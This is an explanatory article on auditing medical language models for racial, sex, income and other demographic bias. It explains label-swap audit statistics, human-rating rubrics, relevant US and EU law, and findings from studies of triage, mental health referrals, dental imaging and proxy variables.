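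In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models from 2026, including GPT-5.3 Instant and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which of two ten-year-olds had the higher risk of obesity. Most of the models usually chose the Black or Hispanic child over the White one. When the question did not mention any group, no model used stigmatising language. A model can evidently avoid offensive statements and still use race as a reason for its answer. Asking today's models the nine questions from 2023 would take an afternoon and would show whether they still make the old claims.

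### How a counterfactual audit works

A counterfactual audit starts with vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented patients. Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 vignettes about painful injuries and asks a model whether to offer each patient a strong painkiller, yes or no. The auditor makes two versions of each vignette, identical except that one says "Black" and the other "White", and submits each version in a new conversation. The auditor also submits one version of each vignette a second time to measure how often the model changes its answer by chance.

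Clinicians who cannot see the labels decide on the right answer to each vignette. Without this reference answer, the auditor would know that two answers differ but not which patient got the worse one, since an opioid can help or harm. Doctors' past decisions are a poor substitute. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) points out that physicians undertreat Black patients' pain compared with White patients', so a model that matched physicians' decisions perfectly would reproduce the gap.

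Suppose the clinicians consider the painkiller right in all 1,000 cases. The model changes its answer in 80 of the identical re-runs (8%) and in 100 of the label swaps (10%). The swaps produce these results:

| | Black version: yes | Black version: no | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White version: yes | 620 | 60 | 680 |
| White version: no | 40 | 280 | 320 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

Most of those changes would probably have happened anyway, so the 10% is not the rate of discrimination. It is two percentage points higher than the rate in the re-runs, and even that difference could be due to chance. If the label had no effect, a gap at least this large between two sets of 1,000 would occur about one time in eight.

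The direction of the changes is more informative. Random variation should favour each group about equally, but here 60 changes go against the Black patient and 40 against the White one. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the answer changed. If b and c are the numbers of changes in each direction,

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 40)² / 100 = 4.0

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the label made no difference, so 4.0 is just significant by the usual convention. The exact version of the test, which calculates how often 100 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 40, gives 5.7%, just above the 5% threshold.

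The model offers the painkiller to 68% of the White versions and 66% of the Black ones, a gap of two points, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about four. If the gap is real, its effect on any one patient would be small, but across a million decisions about Black patients, it would deny 20,000 more of them a painkiller they needed.

McNemar's test can also miss a real effect. If the label swap changed 200 answers, 100 in each direction, the statistic would be zero, even though far fewer answers changed in the re-runs. The label might be leading to worse answers for Black patients with back pain and for White patients with fractures. The auditor should therefore also compare the total number of changed answers with the number in the re-runs, and examine each kind of case separately.

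Repeated runs help average out the randomness in a model's answers, but they do not add new cases. An auditor who runs 100 vignettes ten times each still has evidence about only 100 cases. Analysing the results as 1,000 independent pairs would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

Most audits compare many groups, tasks and models, so some differences can appear by chance. With a 5% significance threshold, each comparison has up to a 5% chance of showing a difference where none exists. Across 20 independent comparisons, the chance of at least one such result can reach 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons the threshold becomes 0.25%, so the painkiller result, with a p-value of 4.6%, would not be significant. The correction also makes small real effects harder to detect, so an auditor should choose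 a few main comparisons in advance and collect enough cases for them.

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* made 108 comparisons of diagnostic accuracy between racial and ethnic groups for three models working from text. GPT-5 showed no significant differences, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash together showed four, with p-values from 0.02 to 0.04. If no model treated any group differently, 108 comparisons at the 5% threshold would produce about five significant results on average. The four differences are therefore weak evidence of bias, and none would survive a Bonferroni correction.

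### The objection to bare labels

In care, a name, a way of speaking, an insurer or the tone of an old note usually conveys a patient's identity, rather than an explicit label such as "Black patient". Testing a model with a bare label may exaggerate bias, because exam questions and textbooks tend to mention race when it is a clue to the diagnosis, and a model trained on them may treat it as one. When DeepSeek-R1 chose the race of its invented patients, its written reasoning referred to diseases being "more prevalent in" a group without giving any figures. According to Omar and colleagues, Yeh and colleagues in Taiwan (2023, unconnected with the Duke study of Scout) found that GPT-3.5 showed less bias when prompts included context than when they lacked it. But a label may also hide bias if the model detects a fairness test and answers more carefully than it would for a patient with a distinctive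 name.

A deeper objection is that race is linked to other conditions that affect health, so it can't simply be varied on its own. Wang and colleagues told the models that "all other conditions are equal" between the two children. Black and Hispanic children in the US do have higher rates of obesity, partly because of differences in income and in access to healthy food and health care. If those conditions really are equal, there is much less reason to expect a difference, and the sensible answer is that the risk is about the same. The experiment can't show whether a model that picks the Black child has learned a racial stereotype or has ignored an artificial instruction and reported the national average.

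Still, medical records do contain bare labels. Mrs Bailey's has an ethnicity field, and an agent that fetches her chart will put that field in the prompt. Changing only the label also isolates the cause, whereas changing a name could signal a different race, class and nationality at once. The objection therefore gives little reason to ignore a failure, though it is a good reason not to treat an audit's result as the rate of discrimination in a clinic. Auditors can address much of the objection by putting the label where it appears in a real record, inside a full chart, and by testing names and other proxies separately.

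### Human ratings instead of swaps

Label swaps would miss some biased answers. For example, a model that recommends the race-based kidney formula to everyone who asks gives the same answer whatever the patient's label. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with EquityMedQA, which contains 4,619 examples designed to provoke biased answers, and with rubrics for the people who grade those answers.

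The graders check whether an answer is inaccurate for some groups, leaves out their experiences, uses stereotypes, ignores social causes of poor health, accepts a prejudiced premise or withholds help from some people. They use one rubric for single answers, another for comparing two answers to the same question, and a third for pairs of questions that differ in the patient's identity or circumstances. Graders using the third rubric also judge whether the ideal answers should differ, whereas a test that only swaps the identity label assumes they should be the same.

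Pfohl and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected 17,099 ratings, mainly of answers from Med-PaLM 2, the company's medical model at the time. Experts in health equity found bias in 12.6% of its answers to EquityMedQA questions, which were designed to elicit bias, and in 3.0% of its answers to ordinary health questions. On the paired questions written by hand, physicians reported bias in 12.7% of pairs and equity experts in 18.3%. The equity experts were also more likely to say that the ideal answers should differ, so even the reference answer can depend on who provides it.

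Ratings of bias were not very consistent. On one mixed set of questions, physicians found bias in 7.8% of answers, while equity experts found it in 22.0% of the same answers. Members of the public reported bias more often than either group. Agreement within each group ranged from modest to poor, depending on the statistic used.

The team's method had a more serious problem when applied to the nine questions from Omiye and colleagues. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false claim about skin thickness, but only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts marked the answer as biased. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended race-based kidney calculators. Human graders can recognise kinds of bias that a yes-or-no audit can't, but a checklist of debunked claims would be more reliable for known errors.

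### What the law requires

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), that includes any provider that takes Medicare payments. A regulation under it, 45 CFR 92.210, covers "patient care decision support tools", a term broad enough to include both a language model and a paper flowchart. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities*, a provider must not discriminate through its use of such tools. It must also make reasonable efforts to identify the tools it uses whose inputs measure any of the six characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

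The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025. All three apply to the hospital or practice, not the model's developer. In its letter, the HHS Office for Civil Rights explains that what counts as reasonable depends on the provider's size, what the vendor disclosed and whether the provider used the tool as its developer intended. The use of race attracts more scrutiny than the use of age, which more often has a clinical purpose. The office also suggests testing whether a tool's output varies with a patient's race or other characteristics, which is in effect a counterfactual audit.

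The duty to identify tools is easier to apply to a calculator with a box for race than to a language model, which processes whatever is in the chart. A language model arguably has an input that measures race if it receives the ethnicity field, but it may not if it infers race from a name. The general ban on discrimination would still apply in the second case. DLA Piper notes that the rule does not directly address implicit bias.

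The regulation, 92.210, was still in force in 2026. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck out provisions of the wider rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The Federal Register notice of the decision (2026) does not list 92.210 among them, but HHS will presumably not use it against a tool that treats transgender patients differently because of their gender identity.

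A separate change may matter more for race. On 23 July 2026 HHS ended liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act for disparate impact, meaning practices that harm a racial group without any intent to do so. HHS will now treat statistical disparities only as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, says the change is limited to Title VI, so the text of 92.210 stands. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, and a hospital could argue that this ban, too, now covers only intentional discrimination. Few hospitals would buy a model in order to discriminate, and if that argument succeeded, the 60-to-40 split in the painkiller audit would be hard to use against a hospital that had bought the model in good faith and never tested it.

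EU law gives less weight to intent. The Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers healthcare, prohibits indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts a racial or ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. The EU's AI Act will also require makers of high-risk systems, including many medical devices, to check their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, though that duty does not yet apply to medical devices.

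## Does the advice change when only the patient's stated identity changes?

The advice changes, but how much depends heavily on what the model is asked. Audits that alter only the patient's stated identity find large differences in how often models recommend a mental health assessment. Decisions about urgency, tests and treatment usually differ by no more than a few patients per hundred. Which group gets more care varies by model, and two studies with some of the same authors found opposite effects for homeless patients.

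### One emergency, many identities

The largest general audit, by the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the team gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each repeated with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. Models suggested CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and no further testing more often for low-income patients. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* adds that patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ were more likely to get recommendations for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments, and that these differences did not match what doctors would recommend.

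*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. A sevenfold difference could mean 7% instead of 1%, or 70% instead of 10%, and these would have very different consequences in a busy emergency department.

An earlier, smaller version of the study shows the absolute effects more clearly. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) had a language model write 500 emergency cases. They made 24 versions of each case, 23 with a stated identity and one control without, and gave them all to nine models. The models chose from fixed answers to four questions: how urgent the case was, how much testing the patient needed, where to treat them (from home to intensive care) and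 whether they needed a mental health assessment.

The team scored each model by converting its answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaging the absolute gap between each group and the control. For a yes-or-no question, a score of 25% means the groups' rates of "yes" answers differed from the control's by an average of 25 percentage points.

| Question | Lowest score of the nine models | Highest score |
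| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgency | 0.7% (Llama 3.1 8B) | 2.3% (GPT-4o) |
| Further testing | 0.3% (Gemma 2 9B) | 1.2% (Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 72B) |
| Place of treatment | 1.0% (Gemma 2 27B) | 2.4% (Phi-3.5 Mini) |
| Mental health assessment | 2.2% (Gemma 2 9B) | 25.0% (Qwen2 72B) |

Across all nine models, Black, Native American, unhoused and transgender patients received about 1.5 to 1.8 more "urgent" ratings per 100 cases than the control patient. For mental health assessments, the increase ranged from 2.5 to 32 per 100 among bisexual, gay or lesbian, unhoused and transgender patients. The models were also more likely to recommend hospital admission for Black, Arab, Middle Eastern, unhoused and transgender patients.

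Averages over many groups can hide a large effect on one of them. Qwen2 72B scored only 1.2% for testing overall, but it raised its testing score for high-income patients by 0.22 on a four-step scale. That is equivalent to moving about one patient in five up a step, such as from an X-ray to a CT scan.

In the preprint's largest single figures, GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for an unhoused patient than for the control, and 40.6% more likely for a transgender man. These figures are harder to interpret because the scores printed beside them imply different rates for the same control patients, which leaves the absolute numbers unclear.

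### Why a sore back led to a mental health assessment

One case was a 45-year-old with lower back pain after lifting a heavy box. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment only when the team described the patient as gay, bisexual, non-binary or transgender. Two physicians reviewed this and similar cases and found no clinical reason for the change.

Describing the patient as heterosexual had the same effect in this case, and in four of the five examples that Omar and colleagues print, so prejudice against a minority can't fully explain it. A doctor would rarely mention sexual orientation in a note about a lifting injury without a reason, so a model may treat any mention of it as a hint that the patient's personal life is relevant. Stereotypes probably matter too, since models recommended assessments considerably more often for LGBTQIA+ patients than for heterosexual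 ones overall. An audit that compares every group only with an unlabelled patient will count both the effect of stereotypes and any effect of the mention itself as bias.

Higher rates of depression among LGBTQIA+ and homeless people could justify asking about mental health more often. Omar and colleagues accept this but consider the increase in the models' recommendations for mental health assessments far too large. The harm would depend on what the assessment replaced. A few extra questions might help some patients, but a doctor who attributed a 70-year-old's chest pain to stress could miss a heart attack.

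### Which of these effects could be chance

The preprint lists as a limitation that it did not control for variability in the models' responses. This matters for the smaller scores because the measure ignores the direction of each gap. It can't fall below zero, and it will be positive even for a fair model that answers partly at random. Suppose 8% of a model's yes-or-no answers changed between identical runs, as in the painkiller audit described earlier. With 500 cases, chance alone would produce an average gap of about one percentage point. Several of the urgency scores are close to that level, but the mental health scores of 22% to 25% are far above it.

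With 23 groups and four questions, there are 92 comparisons, and four or five would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The journal version is stronger on this point because its main patterns remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

Newer models have not clearly improved. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, using 32 identity labels and the same four questions. Its decisions varied with the patient's identity at least as much as GPT-4o's, and seemed to vary more on several measures.

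### The opposite result for dizziness

Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, handled randomness in the models' answers better by repeating every prompt ten times. They wrote 100 emergency cases of dizziness, each with a neutral version and 33 versions that stated different patient identities, and asked 12 models five yes-or-no questions about each version. The study produced 2.04 million answers.

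Mental health referrals again showed the largest differences, but in the opposite direction. Compared with the neutral patient, models referred homeless patients 7.7 percentage points less often, Black homeless patients 9.1 points less and Black transgender women 12.2 points less. The result for income also reversed, as models recommended brain scans 4.0 points more often for low-income patients, who got less testing in the emergency study.

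One possible explanation is that, because anxiety can cause dizziness, models already referred the neutral patient often, leaving more room for the rate to fall. Whatever the reason, a model that over-refers homeless patients with back pain may not over-refer those with other complaints.

The gaps were largest in cases with an unclear diagnosis and shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. This makes sense, because a small influence is more likely to change a decision that was already close. The confidence interval for each referral figure extends about two points either side, which is too narrow if the analysis counted repeated answers as independent evidence.

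### Sex and race together in emergency triage

Most audits change one characteristic at a time, so they could miss effects that appear only when characteristics are combined. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, looked for such effects in triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. They used the records of 190 real patients, which contained vital signs, a pain score and the main complaint. They varied each record to cover every combination of two sexes and six racial groups, and asked seven models for a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

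GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05. That gap of two-thirds of a level equals moving two in three patients up one step in the queue. Claude 3 Sonnet rated Black women at 2.52 and White and Asian men at 3.10. Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini showed no significant differences by sex, race or the two combined.

These results are the opposite of the usual disparities in healthcare, in which minority patients get less care. Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training, which teaches models to avoid offensive or discriminatory answers, may have overcorrected. This explanation is plausible but untested. They also write that White men had the lowest priority in every model, but their table shows this for only three of the seven, including one tie.

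A model can treat groups equally and still triage poorly. In a separate test on 1,000 hospital records, o3-mini gave 43% of patients a less urgent level than the nurse had, compared with 32% for GPT-4o. If a hospital chose a triage model only for its fairness, patients in every group could wait too long.

### Small shifts on dental X-rays

In *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026) tested three models that were current in March 2026: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They gave each model 705 dental X-rays with 12 versions of the prompt, for 25,380 assessments in total. Ten versions stated one of five racial or ethnic groups and one of two sexes, and the other two were controls. Everything else in the prompt stayed the same, including the patient's age (42), private insurance and three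 weeks of toothache.

All three models recommended slightly more invasive treatment for at least one minority group than for White patients. Gemini did so for Black patients, GPT-5.4 for Hispanic patients, and Claude for Black, Asian and Middle Eastern patients. Claude also gave Black patients a worse prognosis and Asian patients a better one. These effects were statistically significant at a strict threshold, but the largest was a shift of 0.055 on a five-point scale, which Saravi and colleagues describe as less than 6% of one category's width.

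That description makes the effect sound smaller than it is, because the models answered in whole numbers and no single prognosis could shift by 5.5% of a category. If each change was a single step, about five or six more Black patients than White patients in every 100 received a prognosis one step worse, such as "fair" instead of "good". This difference is about three times the increase in "urgent" ratings for Black patients in the Mount Sinai preprint, although the questions differ too much for a precise comparison. The effect on care is uncertain because Saravi and colleagues did not check whether any of the recommendations were correct.

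The most useful part of the design is its two controls. One prompt had fields for sex and race marked "Not stated", and the other left the fields out. Neither prompt contained any information about the patient's identity, so differences between the answers show how much a trivial edit can change them.

| Share of answers that changed | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
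| Treatment, after deleting the "Not stated" fields | 5.2% | 11.1% | 2.3% |
| Treatment, after filling them with an identity | 3.8% | 8.2% | 1.9% |
| Confidence, after deleting the fields | 6.5% | 52.3% | 9.2% |
| Confidence, after filling them | 5.0% | 45.6% | 9.7% |

Deleting the empty fields changed about as many answers as filling them in, so most of the changes in GPT-5.4's confidence probably reflect general instability. The evidence of an identity effect is that some changes consistently went in the same direction.

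The models were also poor at diagnosing from the X-rays. Gemini gave an impacted tooth as its main diagnosis for 85% of them and GPT-5.4 for 84%, but experts had marked one in only 36%. Claude diagnosed deep decay in 82%, although the experts had marked it in 46%. Claude also recommended root canal treatment or something similar for 97% of patients. A model that gives nearly everyone the same plan has little room to treat groups differently, so these small effects don't show that a model whose advice depended on the X-ray would treat groups alike. Saravi and colleagues point out that a patient's treatment depended far more on which company's model the dentist used than on the patient's race.

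### When the model writes its own answer

A model's free-text answers can favour one group through the topics they include. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* (2025), researchers in China and France had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing care plans for a scenario where a heart patient becomes upset and insults a nurse after a failed attempt to insert a drip. They varied the patient's sex, age, income, education and home area, and generated 100 plans for each of the 96 combinations. Two researchers then recorded which of eight themes each plan contained.

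Plans for women were 10% less likely than plans for men to cover safety and risk control. Since 89% of all plans covered it, this implies rates of about 94% for men and 85% for women. GPT-4 may have associated anger with danger more strongly in men than in women. Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely than those for high-income patients to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings. Plans for rural patients were 23% more likely to involve the family.

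The number of themes in a plan did not reliably indicate its quality. Two experienced nurses rated 500 of the plans on a five-point scale. They scored plans for low-income patients 0.33 points higher on completeness than plans for middle-income patients, and plans for men 0.34 points higher on safety than plans for women. The average score was 4.47, so most plans were good. The 100 repetitions make the comparisons precise for this one scenario, but they don't establish whether GPT-4 would do the same in others, such as with a calm patient who has diabetes.

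In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested three Chinese models (Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan) on 19 teaching cases with known diagnoses. They varied the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance, asked for lists of diagnoses, tests and treatments, and ran each prompt 25 times. The models recommended sending uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often than insured ones. The gap was significant in 16 of the 19 cases, though Qwen accounted for most of it. The models also recommended this more often for patients from ethnic minorities (1.1 points) and patients with low incomes (0.8 points).

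Liu and colleagues interpret these referrals as a possible refusal to treat people who might not pay, a practice they link to the economics of Chinese hospitals. A referral to somewhere cheaper could also help the patient, so the reason the model gives would matter. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences in recommendations for scans, although the Mount Sinai team did.

Because the cases had known diagnoses, Liu and colleagues could also test whether identity affected accuracy. Accuracy was not consistently lower for any group across the cases, but one case showed a large difference. For a patient with panic attacks, Qwen listed the correct diagnosis among its top three 98% of the time if the patient had only primary education and 31% of the time if they had been to university. An average over all 19 cases would have almost hidden this difference.

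### Audits that found no difference

Young, Enichen and colleagues (2024) took 40 real pain cases from hospital notes and created versions with every combination of race or ethnicity and sex (*Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations*). GPT-4 and Gemini suggested the same opioid treatment regardless of the patient's race, ethnicity or sex, according to Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*.

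A null result from 40 cases is weak evidence, because a study that small can miss a considerable effect. Suppose an auditor compares two groups on a yes-or-no question, and every changed answer goes against the same group. Five such changes would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, since five coin tosses all land the same way 6% of the time. The auditor would need at least six, or 15% of the cases. Young and colleagues compared more groups and more detailed answers, so this threshold doesn't apply exactly to their study.

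*LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used a design better suited to the question, testing ten models on 1,000 cases of acute pain. Half the patients had cancer, which usually makes strong painkillers easier to justify. Comparing the two halves can therefore separate a model's general tendency to prescribe opioids from the effect of a patient's stated identity when the decision is doubtful.

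*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also reported almost no bias, but it checked for prejudiced language instead of comparing versions of the same patient. The paper acknowledges that its questions were not designed to provoke bias. Its scoring also penalized Gemini 2.5 Pro for saying that a patient's African descent made a particular kidney disease more likely, although the reasoning was clinically sound.

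### Why the effects differ so much in size

| Study | Cases | Form of answer | Runs per prompt | One of the larger effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omar and colleagues (emergency preprint) | 500 invented | Fixed choices | 1 | Up to 32 more mental health assessments per 100 patients |
| Tessler and colleagues | 100 invented | Yes or no | 10 | 12 fewer mental health referrals per 100 |
| Lee and colleagues | 190 real triage records | Urgency from 1 to 5 | 1 | Two-thirds of a level |
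| Saravi and colleagues | 705 X-rays with one invented history | Fixed choices | 1 | 5 or 6 prognoses per 100 one step worse |
| Liu and colleagues | 19 teaching cases | Written lists | 25 | 4 or 5 more referrals elsewhere per 100 |
| *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality* | 1 invented | Full care plan | 100 | About 9 fewer plans per 100 covering safety |

Much of the variation in results seems to come from the choice of question. The Mount Sinai team's most dramatic results concern mental health, sexual orientation and homelessness, none of which the dental audit included. Both studies examined the effect of race on physical treatment and found shifts of at most a few patients per 100. The dental audit is therefore weak evidence that newer models are fairer, especially as GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4o when Omar and colleagues asked both the same questions.

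The length of the case probably matters too. Some of the Mount Sinai cases described the patient's problem in a single sentence, so a word like "bisexual" was a large part of the information the model had. In a full chart, the same word might be one of thousands. Clearer diagnostic information reduced the gaps for dizziness, which supports this explanation, and the null result from real hospital notes supports it weakly. Lee and colleagues' triage records were real but brief, and they produced some of the largest racial gaps.

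Limiting a model to fixed answers can exaggerate or conceal differences in its advice. If the probability of recommending a scan is 49% for one patient and 51% for another, the model may answer "no" for the first and "yes" for the second, when a written answer might have told both that a scan was optional. A choice between "urgent" and "not urgent" would also hide a more dismissive tone toward one of them.

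None of these studies measured harm to real patients. They used invented cases, teaching material or old records, and nobody received care based on the answers. Most also had no reference answer for judging who got the better advice. In 2025, Mount Sinai's researchers said they planned to pilot models in hospitals and measure their effect.

### Asking the model to reconsider

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to disregard the patient's identity. The closest test of this in these audits was to question the model after it had answered. Omar and colleagues took 40 cases in which GPT-4o had recommended a mental health assessment for the labelled patient but not for the control, and asked it about the label's influence. The model had cited the patient's identity as a reason in 30 cases, for instance by saying that LGBTQIA+ people are more vulnerable to mental illness, and it withdrew 20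 of those recommendations. It had given only clinical reasons in the other ten cases, and it withdrew four of those recommendations.

UCSF's summary of the journal article reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, which probably refers to the same 20 out of 30. The rate for all 40 cases is 60%. Even that may overstate how well prompting works, because chatbots often change their answers when a user objects. A fairer test would also have challenged GPT-4o on recommendations that doctors agreed with, to see whether it withdrew those just as readily. Someone also has to notice the problem first, and a doctor who sees only one version of the patient has no unlabelled version to compare it with. A standing instruction would avoid that difficulty, and Omar and colleagues' review of earlier studies describes changes to prompts as promising but in need of validation.

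Asking the model to reason step by step before answering had a clearer effect in triage. It cut GPT-4o-mini's gap between White men and Native Hawaiian women from 0.66 to 0.23 of a level, and the differences for Claude 3 Sonnet were no longer significant. GPT-4o still treated racial groups differently, and a combined effect of sex and race became significant. Reasoning did not make the triage more accurate. On the hospital records, GPT-4o matched the nurses' level 57% of the time without reasoning and 51% to 57% with it, depending on the instructions.

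### Removing the labels

Deleting the label is the only remedy here that is certain to stop its effect, because the model never receives it. Deletion works best for details that have no bearing on the task, such as sexual orientation in a note about a lifting injury. For other details, it could make the advice worse. A model that isn't given a patient's sex may not flag a possible pregnancy before an abdominal scan, and Lee and colleagues warn against masking for this reason.

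Deleting identity fields can have side effects. When the "Not stated" fields were removed in the dental audit, GPT-5.4 changed its treatment advice for 11% of the X-rays and declined to assess 4.0% of them, compared with 2.8% when the fields were present. A hospital that removes the ethnicity field should therefore recheck the model's accuracy, as it would after any other change to the prompt.

A practice has to decide separately for each task which patient details to include. Mrs Bailey's practice could leave her ethnicity out of the prompt for advice about her shoulder but keep her age and kidney function, which affect whether naproxen is safe for her. If her doctor had written "52-year-old Black Caribbean woman" in the first line of the note, deleting the ethnicity field would have no effect unless software also removed that phrase.

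## Can a model discriminate when identity is not stated?

A model can discriminate even when the record doesn't state the patient's sex, race or income. It can infer these from other details, or respond to those details directly, so deleting explicit labels may change little. A patient's writing style can also affect the advice. In tests of older models, rewording a message without changing the symptoms altered the advice about managing at home in roughly 5 to 13 more cases per 100 than resending the original message did.

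### How a model fills in a missing label

Suppose Mrs Bailey's practice deletes her ethnicity from the ethnicity field and the text of her notes. Her record still contains her postcode and a blood test for sickle cell trait, an inherited condition that is more common in people of African and Caribbean descent. If 5% of the practice's patients are Black Caribbean, the odds that a patient is Black Caribbean are 1 to 19. If her postcode is four times as common among those patients as among the rest, and the blood test is six times as common, the odds rise to 24 to 19, or a probability of 56%, assuming the two clues are independent. Her surname or a phrase of dialect in a message could raise the probability further.

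A model can learn clues to identity without being programmed to, because training teaches it which words tend to occur together. It may not even need to infer a patient's ethnicity to discriminate. If a postcode often appears in its training data alongside missed appointments, the postcode could directly change the advice given to any group concentrated in that area. Removing every clue would also remove useful information. For example, an anaesthetist may need a patient's sickle cell result, and a patient's insurance can determine which drug they can afford.

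Clinical notes reveal some characteristics much more clearly than others. In the NYU Langone experiment on de-identified notes, BERT almost always predicted the patient's sex correctly. Race is harder to predict. *Write It Like You See It* (2022) describes an earlier model that distinguished White from non-White patients with an AUROC of only 0.62. But *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2022 study showed models can detect race even in notes that never mention it.

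### Proxies in emergency triage

*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 possible proxies on the records of 220 emergency visits. Each proxy had a favourable and an unfavourable sentence. For insurance, the favourable sentence described the patient as having comprehensive private cover, and the unfavourable one described the patient as uninsured and having delayed care because of the cost. GPT-4o-mini gave every patient a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 with the favourable sentence, with the unfavourable one and with neither.

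The average level differed significantly between the two sentences for three-quarters of the 32 proxies, whereas chance would produce only one or two such results. Some proxies moved the level in the same direction whichever sentence the prompt contained, so GPT-4o-mini may have been reacting to the topic itself, as models may have done with sexual orientation in the Mount Sinai cases.

Arrival by ambulance shows how a proxy can produce a racial gap. Among patients with the same triage level, White patients were significantly more likely than Black patients to have come by ambulance, and GPT-4o-mini gave patients higher urgency scores for arriving that way. The resulting gap is the difference in ambulance use multiplied by the effect of ambulance arrival on the score. If 40% of White patients and 30% of Black patients came by ambulance, and this raised urgency by 0.2 of a level, the average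 gap would be 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02 of a level. That is the same as moving two extra White patients in every 100 up one level. The effect of one proxy may be small, but several could add up, and an audit that changes only the race label would miss all of them.

The study has some weaknesses. Its prompts also stated each patient's race and gender, so it doesn't test what happens when those labels are missing. Some of the sentences contain information that a triage nurse might reasonably use, such as fear of a violent partner or a hospital discharge within the past two weeks. The ambulance sentence also says the patient had trouble finding transport, so GPT-4o-mini may have responded to the delay instead of the ambulance.

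### The same symptoms in different words

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) rewrote about 200 patient messages in nine ways. The messages were either questions attached to invented cancer records or posts from a medical forum on Reddit. Two of the rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender. The others changed only the style or typing, for example by making the language more dramatic or adding extra spaces. Four models (GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med) answered each version three times. Another copy of Llama 3 then classified whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

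The table covers advice about managing at home. The figures are percentage points above the rate at which answers changed when the team asked the original question again. The last column includes only messages for which the team had a clinician's answer.

| Rewrite | Advice changed in either direction | Changed to managing at home | Wrongly changed to managing at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
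| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The middle column counts only changes towards less care, so it does not show that 6.5% more patients who write colourfully end up at home. About half the extra changes for colourful language, and more than two-thirds for uncertain language, were apparently towards more care. Overall accuracy did not change. The results are better evidence that the models were unstable than that they consistently recommended less care for certain writers. Messages in lower case may be an exception, since nearly all their extra changes were towards managing at home.

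Women fared worse than men in several comparisons. Across most of the rewrites, the models were more likely to stop advising women than men to see a clinician, including when the clinicians thought the women should see one. Adding extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men. Gourabathina and colleagues also removed all gender markers, asked each model to guess the patient's gender and compared the guessed groups. The gaps were similar, which is direct evidence that a difference can persist when gender is not stated, though patients whom a model guesses to be women may also differ in their complaints.

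The evidence about other groups is weaker. The team used typing errors to represent patients with limited English or little experience of computers, and uncertain language to represent people with health anxiety, but patients from these groups did not write the messages. Typing errors also had the smallest effect on changes towards managing at home. The study did not test dialect, though it cites earlier research in which language models associated African American English with racial stereotypes.

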